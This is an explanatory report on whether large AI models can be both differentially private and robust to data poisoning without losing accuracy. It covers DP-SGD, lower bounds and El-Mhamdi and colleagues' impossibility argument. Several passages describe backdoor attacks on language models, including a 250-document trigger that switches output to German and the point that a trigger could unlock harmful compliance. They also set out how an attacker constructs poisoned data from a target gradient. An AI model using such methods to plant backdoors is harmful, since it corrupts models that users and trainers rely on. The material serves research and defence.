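# Whether large AI models can be private and resistant to data poisoning without losing accuracy

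## What privacy, poisoning robustness and a fundamental trade-off mean

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. That text contains private information about people, and it can contain material from attackers, since anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into a training set. Here, a model is private if it reveals little about any single contributor to its training data, and robust to data poisoning if text planted by an attacker can do little to change its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a large model can have both properties and remain as accurate as an unprotected one. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that it cannot. Others attribute the loss of accuracy to today's methods, data and computing budgets, or think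 the usual guarantees measure the wrong thing.

Suppose a language model's training data includes a neighbourhood newsletter that gives a woman's name and mobile number. It also includes a few hundred pages from an attacker, each of which begins like an ordinary article, then contains an odd phrase, then turns into nonsense. After training, a stranger who types the woman's name might get her number, and a user whose prompt contains the odd phrase might get nonsense. In both cases a tiny amount of text has a large influence on what the model produces, and the defences against both work by limiting that influence. These defences may also reduce accuracy, because the same limit applies to pages worth learning from.

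### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical definition of privacy for training data. It compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D that includes the newsletter, and the other uses D′, which is the same dataset without it. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models, some more probable than others. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one item and for every set S of possible outcomes,

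Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here S could be "all models that complete the woman's name with her number". The inequality has to hold with D and D′ in either order, so it limits how much the odds can change whether an item is added or removed.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the outcome of training could not depend on the data at all, and the model would be useless. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is about 7.39. If a model trained without the newsletter would produce the phone number with a probability of 0.1%, training with the newsletter can raise that to at most about 0.74%, plus δ. At ε = 10 the factor is 22,026, which puts practically no limit on an event that had a 0.1% chance. Still, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, counts ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable.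 It acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the right value, and cites evidence that real attacks achieve less than the formula permits.

The small number δ allows for the bound to fail. Ponomareva and colleagues interpret it using a worst case in which each record has a probability δ of being completely revealed. With n records, an attacker would then expect to identify δn of them, so δ should be far below 1/n. With the common methods of adding noise, the bound loosens instead of failing this drastically.

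The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows and whatever anyone does with the model afterwards. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) even allows for an adversary who controls all the rest of the training data. But the guarantee only limits the difference that one item makes. If the woman's employer also lists her number on its website, a differentially private model may still learn it from that site.

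### What counts as one item

The guarantee depends on what counts as "one item", which researchers call the privacy unit. In a hospital database it might be one patient's row. Running text has no such natural unit, so trainers cut it into sequences of fixed length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the simplest way of applying DP protects one sequence. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in Google's one-billion-parameter model of the same name. A trainer could instead protect a whole document, or all the text that one person wrote. Two models can therefore both have ε = 2 and offer very different protection. Some authors also define neighbouring datasets by replacing an item instead of removing one, which makes the guarantee about twice as strong at the same ε.

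When private information appears in several units, the privacy guarantee weakens according to a rule called group privacy. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private for one item, it is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-private for k items together, so the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). If three websites reprint the newsletter, the factor at ε = 2 becomes e^6, about 403, and the 0.1% chance could rise to roughly 40%. With five copies the factor is e^10, the same 22,026 as before, and the guarantee offers almost no protection.

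The other term, δ, also gets worse. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which one user contributes up to 20 examples to a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example. For that user's data as a whole, the guarantee weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Abadi and colleagues describe group privacy as graceful degradation, but that understates the loss, because δ grows exponentially. These figures are upper limits, and five copies may leak much less than the formula allows. To give people a useful guarantee, a trainer can cap how much each person contributes, or protect each person's data as a whole from the start, which requires more noise.

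### How private training works

Ordinary training repeats one small operation many thousands of times. The trainer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for them, which is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, showing how to change the parameters so as to fit those examples better. Then the trainer moves the parameters a little in that direction. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard private method, changes this routine in two places. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, with the noise written as it falls on the average, each round goes like this:

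1. The trainer draws a random batch. Each of the N examples enters it independently with probability q, so the batch holds about B = qN examples.
2. The trainer computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch and clips it: a gradient longer than a threshold C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. The trainer averages the clipped gradients.
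4. The trainer adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of that average, with standard deviation σC/B. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. The trainer updates the parameters with the noisy average and starts again.

Clipping is necessary because a single strange example can have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, the newsletter can shift the average by at most C/B, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. Both steps harm learning, since the noise makes each update less accurate and clipping distorts the average by giving examples with long gradients less weight than they should have.

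Each round also uses up some of the privacy budget, and the calculated total depends on how tight the proof is. For 10,000 rounds with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues report that the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training and noise because its proof was tighter. The calculation also assumes that batches are random samples. Many people who train models instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, but still report the stronger privacy guarantee that random sampling would give. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate.

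*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the noise-batch ratio is a better guide than the noise multiplier to how well a model will learn. The ratio is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient, while the multiplier describes the noise on the sum of the gradients and mostly governs privacy. With C set to 1, the ratio is σ/B, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. For σ = 1, it is 0.001 with a batch of 1,000 examples and 0.000001 with a batch of a million.

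Large batches help private training a great deal, but the computation for each round grows with batch size. If the dataset stays the same size, each example also enters more of the batches, which weakens privacy unless the trainer raises σ.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting training data to change what the trained model does. We can measure an attacker's power as a fraction of the data or as a number of documents, and for large models the difference is enormous. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fraction of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues planted. In one run they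 planted 250 documents, about 0.00016% of the tokens. As a dataset grows, a fixed fraction amounts to more documents, while a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller fraction. We may therefore learn little about an attacker who plants a fixed number of documents from a theorem about one who controls a fixed fraction of the data.

Attackers also have different goals. Some try to make the model produce more mistakes for everybody. The 2023 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and lists it separately from targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, like the strange phrase in the attacker's pages. If the attacker planted different text with it, the same phrase could make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

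The difference matters for any claim about accuracy because general damage lowers a model's test scores, while a good backdoor leaves them unchanged. The attacker wants the model to look normal until the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues therefore use three measures in their experiments with a trigger that switches the model from English to German. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts on which it doesn't switch, and near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong phrase on which it doesn't switch. A perfect attack gets 100% on all three, so testing only ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

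### Proofs and tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that no set of up to k poisoned items can change a given output. One simple defence for neural networks sorts the training pages into 1,001 separate groups by a fixed rule based only on each page's own text, trains a small model on each group, and has the models vote on the answer. A planted page goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by 101 votes, 50 added pages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. The proof covers at most 50 pages in this case, and it guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The drawback is that each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data.

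A defence that has only passed tests offers weaker assurance, because it is known to resist just the attacks that researchers tried. Ponomareva and colleagues explain the difference for privacy, where DP is the certificate. An attack on a trained model gives a lower bound on how much it leaks, while a DP proof gives an upper bound that no new attack can raise. The same logic applies to poisoning, where testing may be even less reliable because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

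Tests still have value. When attackers see only a model's predictions, researchers measure far less leakage than the proofs allow. Either the proofs are too pessimistic or the attacks are too weak, and it is hard to know which. A model with a proven guarantee may therefore lose accuracy to protect against attacks that nobody can carry out.

### Four meanings of "trade-off"

The difference in accuracy between a protected model and a comparable unprotected one is usually called the utility gap. In 2023, the best private image classifier that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of, trained on the ImageNet collection without extra data, got 32.4% of images right at ε = 8, while the same model without privacy got 76.8%. A trade-off between privacy and accuracy can mean four different things, and these two percentages are consistent with all of them. The differences are easier to see in a simpler task,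 in which N people each send in a number between 0 and 1 and someone wants the average. Training is similar, since every update averages gradients.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for any method, however much data it has. Suppose each person submits one number, 1% of the people are attackers, and 1% of the numbers are 1 while the rest are 0. If the attackers sent the ones, the honest average is 0. If honest people sent the ones and the attackers sent zeros, the honest average is about 0.01. The data look identical in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least about 0.005 in one of them, even with a million more answers in the same proportions.

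The trade-off may instead be unavoidable for a given number of people but shrink as more join. One person among N can move the average by at most 1/N, so noise of around 1/(εN) is enough to make it private. At ε = 1, that is about 0.01 for a hundred people and a millionth for a million. No private method can do much better across all datasets, but with enough people the loss of accuracy hardly matters. The effect of poisoning can also shrink. If the number of attackers is fixed at 250, their share of the average falls as more honest people join.

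A third possibility is that a method exists that avoids the loss of accuracy, but running it takes too much computation. For theorists, "too much" means that no algorithm can solve the problem in a reasonable time. Engineers more often mean that the computation is too expensive. Ponomareva and colleagues think that a sufficiently large dataset and a large computing budget could perhaps give nearly the accuracy of a non-private model at ε ≤ 10. Much of that budget would pay for larger batches.

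A loss of accuracy can also come from one particular algorithm. Some DP software saves memory by clipping the average gradient of a small group of examples instead of clipping each example's gradient. This shortcut requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee, which lowers accuracy. The drop from ε ≈ 9.34 to ε ≈ 1.26 is an even clearer example, because part of the apparent loss came from how people had calculated the privacy guarantee.

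Authors use "fundamental" both for the permanent limit and for the limit that fades with more data. Both uses are defensible, since neither limit depends on the choice of method. But a bigger dataset would help only with the second, and much of the disagreement over large models comes from confusing the two. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and security fundamental and inescapable, although the privacy bound they present shrinks as the number of contributors grows, and only their poisoning bound stays constant for a fixed fraction of attackers. Ponomareva and colleagues say that the relevant question is usually how much computation and data a private model needs. The two positions on privacy are mathematically compatible. The two groups disagree about whether anyone will have enough data for models of the size that people want to build.

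## The argument that securing large models must cost accuracy

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, without analysing any particular model, that training a large model amounts to averaging vectors from many people. They then apply theorems showing that nobody can compute such an average privately, or protect it from malicious contributors, without some error. The theorems are sound, apart from one missing condition. How far they apply to language models depends on the claim that training amounts to averaging, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove only in part.

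### Three assumptions about the data

The argument begins with the source of the training data, most of which comes from users as posts, emails or text typed on a phone. The data therefore contains sensitive information, and some of it comes from fake users. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) mention in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect text generators to make the problem worse and warn that attackers may not remain a minority.

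El-Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that large models are high-dimensional, sometimes with trillions of parameters, and that they memorise their data. They think a model must memorise much of its training data to become highly accurate, a view that draws on a theory by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Finally, they assume that users are heterogeneous, meaning that people write about different things in different ways and disagree with each other. For example, if a platform asks its users which words are abusive, honest people will give conflicting answers.

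The claim that web text is user-generated and varied is easy to accept. The claim that high accuracy requires memorisation is less certain, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues write only that it "seems to require" it. But neither of their theorems depends on memorisation. They involve only the number of users N, the number of attackers f, the number of coordinates d in each user's vector, and a limit Δ on the length of those vectors. The theorems account for heterogeneity through Δ, since vectors can lie far apart only if some of them are long.

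### From training to averaging

Suppose user n's data contributes a loss L_n, and the trainer adds a term R that discourages extreme parameter values. The gradient of the total loss is then

∇Loss = Σ ∇L_n + ∇R = (1/N) Σ g_n, where g_n = N∇L_n + ∇R.

In the way people train models today, every update needs the average of N vectors, one from each user, and each vector has as many coordinates as the model has parameters. This doesn't rule out some other way of training that avoids averages.

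To make their argument apply to every learning method, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use least squares. Each user holds a vector x_n, and the task is to find the θ that minimises Σ‖θ − x_n‖². The gradient is 2Σ(θ − x_n), which is zero exactly when θ is the average of the x_n. If three users hold the numbers 1, 2 and 6, for example, the best θ is 3. A method that could learn securely from any data with any loss function could therefore compute averages securely, so if secure averaging is impossible, no such method exists.

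That proof is valid, but "in general" means only that security reduces accuracy on at least one learning problem, with at least some data. A developer training a language model needs a method that works for predicting text, which might be an easier case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that secure training of large models "seems at least as hard as secure mean estimation", which is a judgement about likelihood, not a theorem.

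For poisoning, they have a stronger result to rely on. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn together without a trusted server while some of them behave maliciously. Suppose the machines have an averaging method whose result lies within C·D of the honest machines' average whenever the honest machines' vectors are at most a distance D apart. Let K be the largest difference between any two honest machines' gradients at the same parameters, which measures heterogeneity. Then the machines can learn until the gradient of the honest machines' average loss is no larger than about C·K. Conversely, any learning method with that guarantee yields an averaging method with the same constant C, so the best C achievable for averaging determines the best guarantee achievable for learning.

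The result also covers non-convex losses, whose surfaces can have many separate valleys, as those of neural networks do. But a small gradient only means that training has reached a nearly flat part of the surface, so a bound on the gradient doesn't determine how many questions the model will get wrong. The converse also concerns learning methods that work for every collection of losses that meets some mild conditions, so it has the same gap as the least-squares argument. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite no matching equivalence for privacy. They instead describe the difficulty of private averaging as evidence that private learning is difficult.

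### The privacy bound

Suppose each of N users contributes a vector with d coordinates and a length of at most Δ, and the estimate must be (ε, δ)-differentially private with one user's whole contribution as the privacy unit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a theorem by Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. For every such method, there is a dataset on which

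E‖estimate − true average‖² ≥ Ω( σ(ε, δ) · dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴) ).

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times", and σ(ε, δ) is a factor that grows as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

The main part of the formula, dΔ²/N², is the error from simply adding noise to the average. As with single numbers, the noise must be about as large as the shift that one user can cause, here Δ/N. Every coordinate needs noise because the user could shift the average in any direction, and the squared errors of the d coordinates add up to d·(Δ/N)². Kattis and Nikolov prove that when the vectors can lie anywhere in a ball, no private method can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor, so the bound needs no logarithms in that case. This considerably strengthens El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument, because with a trillion parameters (log 2d)⁴ is about 640,000, and few people would worry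 about a bound 640,000 times smaller.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues next assume that Δ grows like √d, as it would if a typical coordinate were around 1 in size. Without the logarithms and the privacy factor, the bound becomes d²/N². The error can then be small only if there are many more users than parameters. A model with trillions of parameters would need far more users than there are people on Earth. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would also like legislators to impose values of ε much smaller than 1. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 raises the minimum squared error about a hundredfold.

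The conclusion depends on the assumption that Δ grows and on measuring error in absolute terms. If error is instead measured relative to the length of the vectors, N would have to exceed only about √d, which is a million for a model with a trillion parameters.

The theorem is also misstated. A method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private, and its error never exceeds Δ. But with a trillion parameters and 100,000 users, the claimed lower bound on squared error, dΔ²/N², is 100Δ², so it can't hold for every private method. Kattis and Nikolov limit their theorem to small errors for this reason, and the restated version omits the limit. When corrected, the theorem implies that a private method can do little better with these numbers than one that ignores the data. That would still be enough to support El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument.

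### Why accurate averages give people away

A cleverer method than adding Gaussian noise can't protect people with less error, because an observer can use a long list of accurate averages to work out who is in the data.

Suppose a study records d attributes of n people, each +1 or −1 as if by a coin flip, and publishes the average of each attribute with noise of about 0.3 added for privacy. To find out whether Alice took part, an observer who knows her attributes multiplies each one by its published average and adds up the products. If Alice took part, her record makes up 1/n of every average, which raises the total by about d/n. If she didn't, the total is random and typically lies within about 0.3√d of zero.

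With 1,000 participants and 10,000 attributes, Alice's presence adds 10 to the total, while chance fluctuations are around 30, so the noise hides her. With 10 million attributes, her presence adds 10,000 and the fluctuations are only around 950, so the observer can be practically certain that she took part. Each average reveals almost nothing about Alice, but the observer can combine ten million of them. The noise stops protecting her when d is on the order of n².

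This calculation rules out only one kind of noise. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proves a similar result for every possible method, using a tool that the cryptographers Boneh and Shaw invented to combat piracy. For example, a film distributor might hide a different string of d bits in each customer's copy, and some customers might combine their copies into a pirate version. Boneh and Shaw assume that wherever all of those customers' copies have the same bit, the pirate version has it too. The strings form a fingerprinting code if a tracing procedure can use the pirate version to identify at least one of the culprits, while almost never naming an innocent customer.

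Bun and colleagues replace the customers with people in a dataset, and the pirates with the method that computes the averages:

1. Each of n people gets one of the strings as their record. The method estimates, for every position, what share of the people have a 1, and each estimate may be wrong by up to 1/3.
2. The observer rounds each estimate to 0 or 1. Where everybody has a 1, the true share is 1, the estimate is at least 2/3, and it rounds to 1. Where everybody has a 0, it rounds to 0. The rounded list therefore counts as a pirate copy.
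3. The observer runs the tracing procedure, which names somebody in the dataset.
4. If that person's record had been missing, the tracing procedure would almost never have named them, because they would have been innocent.

Differential privacy doesn't allow such a large difference. If a method uses 1,000 people's records and gives accurate answers at least two thirds of the time, the tracing procedure must name some particular person with a probability of at least about 0.00067. At ε = 1 and with a negligible δ, removing that person's record can't lower that probability below about 0.00025. But a good fingerprinting code can keep the chance of accusing an innocent person below one in a million, so the method can't be both accurate and private.

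The number of people needed to prevent this depends on the length of the strings. The mathematician Gábor Tardos constructed codes for n people that need only about n² bits, so d attributes are enough to trace about √d people. A private method therefore needs at least √d people, up to logarithmic factors, to get all the averages within 1/3. Without privacy, a random sample of size proportional to log d would give that accuracy for the population. For a smaller error α, the requirement rises to about √d/α. Bun and colleagues show this by padding a small dataset with copies of a public record. A precise answer for the padded dataset gives a rough answer for the small one, so a private method that reached error α with too few people could also break the √d limit.

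Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, later sharpened the bound to √(d·log(1/δ))/ε people for a fixed accuracy, which Gaussian noise matches up to a constant factor. Kattis and Nikolov extended the result from strings of bits to other kinds of vectors. The result for a ball follows directly, because a cube fits inside the ball and each corner of the cube encodes a string of bits. A method that handles every vector in the ball must therefore also handle those strings.

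These results concern the worst dataset for a given method, and real gradients may reveal less. But the bad datasets aren't especially unusual, since Bun and colleagues show that the √d limit also holds when the records are independent random samples with unrelated attributes. They also mention that the tracing attack is closely related to one that other researchers had used to violate the privacy of public genetic datasets.

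### The poisoning bound

In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem about poisoning, f of the N users are attackers. A method sees all N vectors, none of them longer than Δ, and must estimate the average of the honest ones without knowing which those are. No method can guarantee that its squared error will be at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²).

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any direction, represented by a vector u of length 1. Suppose N − f users send −Δu and the other f send Δu. These vectors have two possible explanations:

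- The f users who sent Δu are attackers, and the honest average is −Δu.
- The f users who sent Δu are an honest minority, and the attackers are hiding among those who sent −Δu. The honest users then consist of N − 2f people at −Δu and f people at Δu, so their average is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.

The two averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. As in the earlier example of zeros and ones, the method receives the same data in both cases, so in at least one of them its error must be at least half that distance, fΔ/(N − f). No amount of computation can avoid this error, because the data don't show which case is the true one.

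Squaring fΔ/(N − f) gives f²Δ²/(N − f)², which is twice the value in the theorem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that they could have stated a bound arbitrarily close to the larger value. In their illustration, the model has 10¹² parameters and one user in a thousand is malicious, which they consider extremely optimistic given how many fake accounts there are. They again take Δ² to be about d, or 10¹². With N = 1,000 and f = 1, the proof gives a minimum squared error of 10¹²/999², or about 10⁶, which is the figure they report. The theorem's formula gives half that, about 500,000. A squared error of a million is a distance of only 1,000 between vectors that can be a million long.

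If a trainer always sides with the majority, the estimate is exactly right when the f outliers are attackers but wrong by the full 2fΔ/(N − f) when they are an honest minority. That minority then has no influence on what the model learns. Farhadkhani and colleagues think it would be unethical to discard people's data for differing from the majority in applications such as content moderation, where there is often no agreed right answer. The dilemma disappears when honest users all send the same vector and outnumber the attackers. The damage attackers can do therefore depends on how much honest people disagree, which is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues emphasize heterogeneity.

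The theorem is about how far attackers can move an average. It doesn't establish that moving the average will make a model less accurate on ordinary questions, or how many poisoned documents would create a backdoor.

### Can planted text do as much harm as a false gradient?

In the theorem, an attacker can send any vector up to length Δ. Such an attacker can carry out any poisoning attack by computing gradients from the poisoned data. It is much less obvious that someone who plants web pages can carry out any gradient attack, because the trainer computes the gradient from the planted text, and perhaps no text produces the harmful gradient the attacker wants.

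Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the reverse for a restricted kind of federated learning, in which users keep their data on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server. Each user trains a personal model, the server maintains a common model, and a penalty keeps the personal models close to it. In a gradient attack, one user sends the server made-up gradients.

The theorem assumes that the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), that the learning rate is constant, and that the system will learn any user's preferred model if that user supplies enough data consistent with it. Under these conditions, if an attacker can bring the common model to some target by sending gradients that settle down to a fixed vector, then some dataset can also bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

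The attacker constructs this dataset by working backwards. First, the attacker works out which constant gradient g would hold the common model at the target against the pull of the other users. Then the attacker finds a personal model that would produce g honestly. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the two models, that personal model is the target minus g/(2λ). Finally, the attacker makes up random questions and answers them as the personal model would. With enough of these examples, the system learns the personal model, and the common model moves to the target. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) argues that this refutes the idea that attackers who can only poison data are less dangerous. The attack relies on a property that honest users want, which is that anyone who provides enough data gets the model they prefer.

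Taking complete control of a model can require a lot of poisoned data, however. In linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the answers, a single data point is enough, but its input grows in proportion to N and its answer in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers might catch it. An attacker who keeps every input to a normal size can use a number of data points that grows as N², so doubling the number of users would quadruple the poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoors, but they weren't trying to take complete control of a model.

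Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a gradient attack on handwritten digit recognition. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker tried to make the common model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack worked when the penalty was the squared distance between models but failed when it was the plain distance, which limits each user's influence on the common model. A small design change can therefore prevent an attacker from completely controlling the common model.

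But it can't remove the attacker's influence altogether. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence to extend the older impossibility results to data poisoning. They show that no method can guarantee an error below f/(N − f) times the largest disagreement between honest users, even if every honest user supplies as much data as the method asks for. If at least half the users are malicious, no method can guarantee an error within any multiple of that disagreement.

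Deep neural networks generally don't meet the conditions of the equivalence. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's parameters but not its answers, so there is no single "preferred model" for the system to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their theory only to the last layer of a network, with the other layers frozen, and even there the attacker must be able to create inputs that produce whatever internal representation the attack requires. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover the pretraining of a language model, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim it only for the setting in which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved it. For language models, it is still unknown how much of a gradient attacker's power a person gains by planting text.

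### When the data are alike

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that homogeneous learning, in which all honest users draw their data from the same distribution, can be secure. Some methods provably resist poisoning if honest users outnumber the attackers and each can supply plenty of data. With that much data, the honest users' gradients become nearly identical, which leaves attackers little disagreement to exploit.

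They also say that homogeneous learning is "intuitively" private, because removing one of many similar users hardly changes the best parameters. This claim is weaker than their claim about poisoning. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including one with an unusual person in it, so having similar users isn't enough to guarantee it. But the intuition is reasonable, and it suggests that privacy would need less noise if a trainer could be sure that the data are similar.

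El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that most of the theory of learning, including most of the theory of secure learning, assumes that people's texts all come from one distribution. They regard this assumption as dangerously unrealistic for large models, and they are surely right that web text is heterogeneous. But their theorems allow any vectors within a ball, which is an extreme form of heterogeneity. Real training data lie somewhere between identical users and the two opposed clusters in the proof, and they don't measure where.

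### Federated learning and private fine-tuning

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply to several published results that seem to contradict the argument. They also reply to the popular belief that federated learning protects privacy because the data never leave people's devices, which they call an extremely damaging misconception. Federated learning aims to produce a model as good as one trained on all the data in one place. If such a model memorises its training data, it will do so wherever the data are, and cryptography that hides the gradients from the server won't prevent it. They mention hospital systems for detecting COVID-19 whose developers used federated learning as a justification without adding differential privacy. This reply is convincing, since keeping data on a device doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

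Their reply to models with real privacy guarantees is that the guarantees often protect too little. Some researchers protect single words or examples, with ε of 3 or more. For a secret that someone repeats in five emails, the group privacy rule then gives a factor of at least e¹⁵, or more than three million. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that better calculations exist, but say that the guarantee still degrades quickly. They also cite criticism of companies for choosing very large budgets, such as ε = 14 in Apple's iOS 10. (They object to differential privacy itself as well, because a person's secrets may be in other people's data.)

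*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reports the result that looks most like a counterexample. El-Mhamdi and colleagues correctly point out that only the fine-tuning was private. The model had already been trained on a huge collection of text without any protection, and was then trained privately on a smaller dataset for a specific task. The privacy guarantee covers people in the smaller dataset but nobody in the original collection, so good results from private fine-tuning can't refute a claim about training from scratch.

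The same reply doesn't work against VaultGemma, which Google trained after El-Mhamdi and colleagues had written their paper, using differential privacy from the start. They could still object to its privacy unit, which is a single sequence, whereas their theorem is about protecting everything a person has written.

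## The argument that the cost shrinks with more data and better methods

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' two theorems give minimum errors for a given number of people, parameters and attackers. Someone who doubts that large models must lose much accuracy can accept both theorems and ask how much those errors matter and whether they shrink. This case draws on work in learning theory and statistics that researchers did for other purposes, mostly before El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, so it isn't a direct rebuttal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a later paper on trade-offs, cites their argument without disputing it.

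### The same errors on a relative scale

In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example, one user in a thousand is malicious, and the squared error summed over a trillion coordinates is at least a million. If that minimum error is spread evenly, each coordinate is off by only about 0.001, while a typical coordinate is around 1 in size.

The privacy bound also looks milder on this scale. Suppose N = 100 million users each contribute a vector with d = 1 trillion coordinates and a length of up to a million. Without the logarithms and the privacy factor, the minimum squared error is d²/N², or 100 million. The error therefore has a length of 10,000, which is 1% of the maximum length of one user's vector.

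But training uses the average of the vectors, which can be much shorter than the vectors themselves. If the 100 million vectors pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, leaving an average of length 100. The privacy error would then be a hundred times longer than the average. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites observations of a similar effect in large models, where the noise often greatly exceeds the gradient.

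Even that needn't ruin training, because the noise points in a random direction. In this example, the noise along the average gradient is only about 0.01, compared with a signal of 100. Nearly all the noise falls in other directions, where it does harm only if the loss is sensitive to changes in those directions.

An attacker, by contrast, can choose the direction of the error. In the proof of the poisoning theorem, every vector lies along a single line, so the whole error of 1,000 falls in one direction. If that direction controlled the model's response to one phrase, the attacker could change that response completely without affecting the rest of the model. Rescaling therefore weakens the privacy bound much more than the poisoning bound.

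### How the cost of privacy falls with data

What developers care about is the loss, and for convex problems theorists know how much privacy adds to it. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, consider training on n examples when no example's gradient is longer than L and the parameters must stay within a region of diameter D. They show that the best private method ends with an average loss above the minimum by about

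L · D · √d / (εn),

up to logarithmic factors. A noisy form of gradient descent achieves this, and no private method can do better on every dataset. The lower bound holds even for very simple losses, and its proof builds on the fingerprinting argument of Bun and colleagues.

With a fixed number of parameters, the cost vanishes as n grows. Take a convex model with a million parameters, ε = 1 and L · D = 1, which means that even the worst parameters have a loss at most 1 above the minimum. Any method that learns from a limited random sample also loses about 1/√n on new data, with or without privacy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two costs are:

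| Examples | Cost of privacy | Cost of a limited sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The costs are equal when n reaches d/ε². With more data than that, privacy is the smaller problem.

The error added by privacy falls even faster for strongly convex loss functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With L = D = 1, it is about d/(ε²n²), or one millionth for a million examples and the same million parameters. The squared distance in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' least-squares argument is a loss function of this kind. Their privacy bound is also d/N² if we set Δ = 1 and ignore the logarithms and the privacy factor. The pessimists and the optimists therefore use essentially the same formula but disagree about which values of d, N and Δ to use.

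Larger models don't necessarily cancel the benefit of more data. If a developer doubles both the number of parameters (d) and the amount of data (n), √d/n still falls by a factor of about 1.4.

That calculation assumes that L and D stay the same, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues would dispute. If gradients grow in length like √d, the accuracy loss scales as d/(εn), and private learning again needs more people than parameters. Clipping can keep the gradients short, but it distorts their average. There is also a limit on n, which counts privacy units. The web contains trillions of sequences of text, but if the guarantee covers everything a person has written, n can't exceed about eight billion. With a billion people, a trillion parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula still gives only 0.01 · L · D, so the outcome depends mostly on how large L · D is for a real model.

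Better methods have also reduced the amount of computation. Bassily and colleagues' algorithm takes n² steps for n examples, which is a trillion steps for a million examples. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Feldman, Koren and Talwar that reaches the optimal rates for new data in time proportional to n. All these results concern convex losses, which neural networks don't have. For a language model, the formulas suggest what might happen as the data grow, but only measurements can confirm it.

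### When the number of parameters stops mattering

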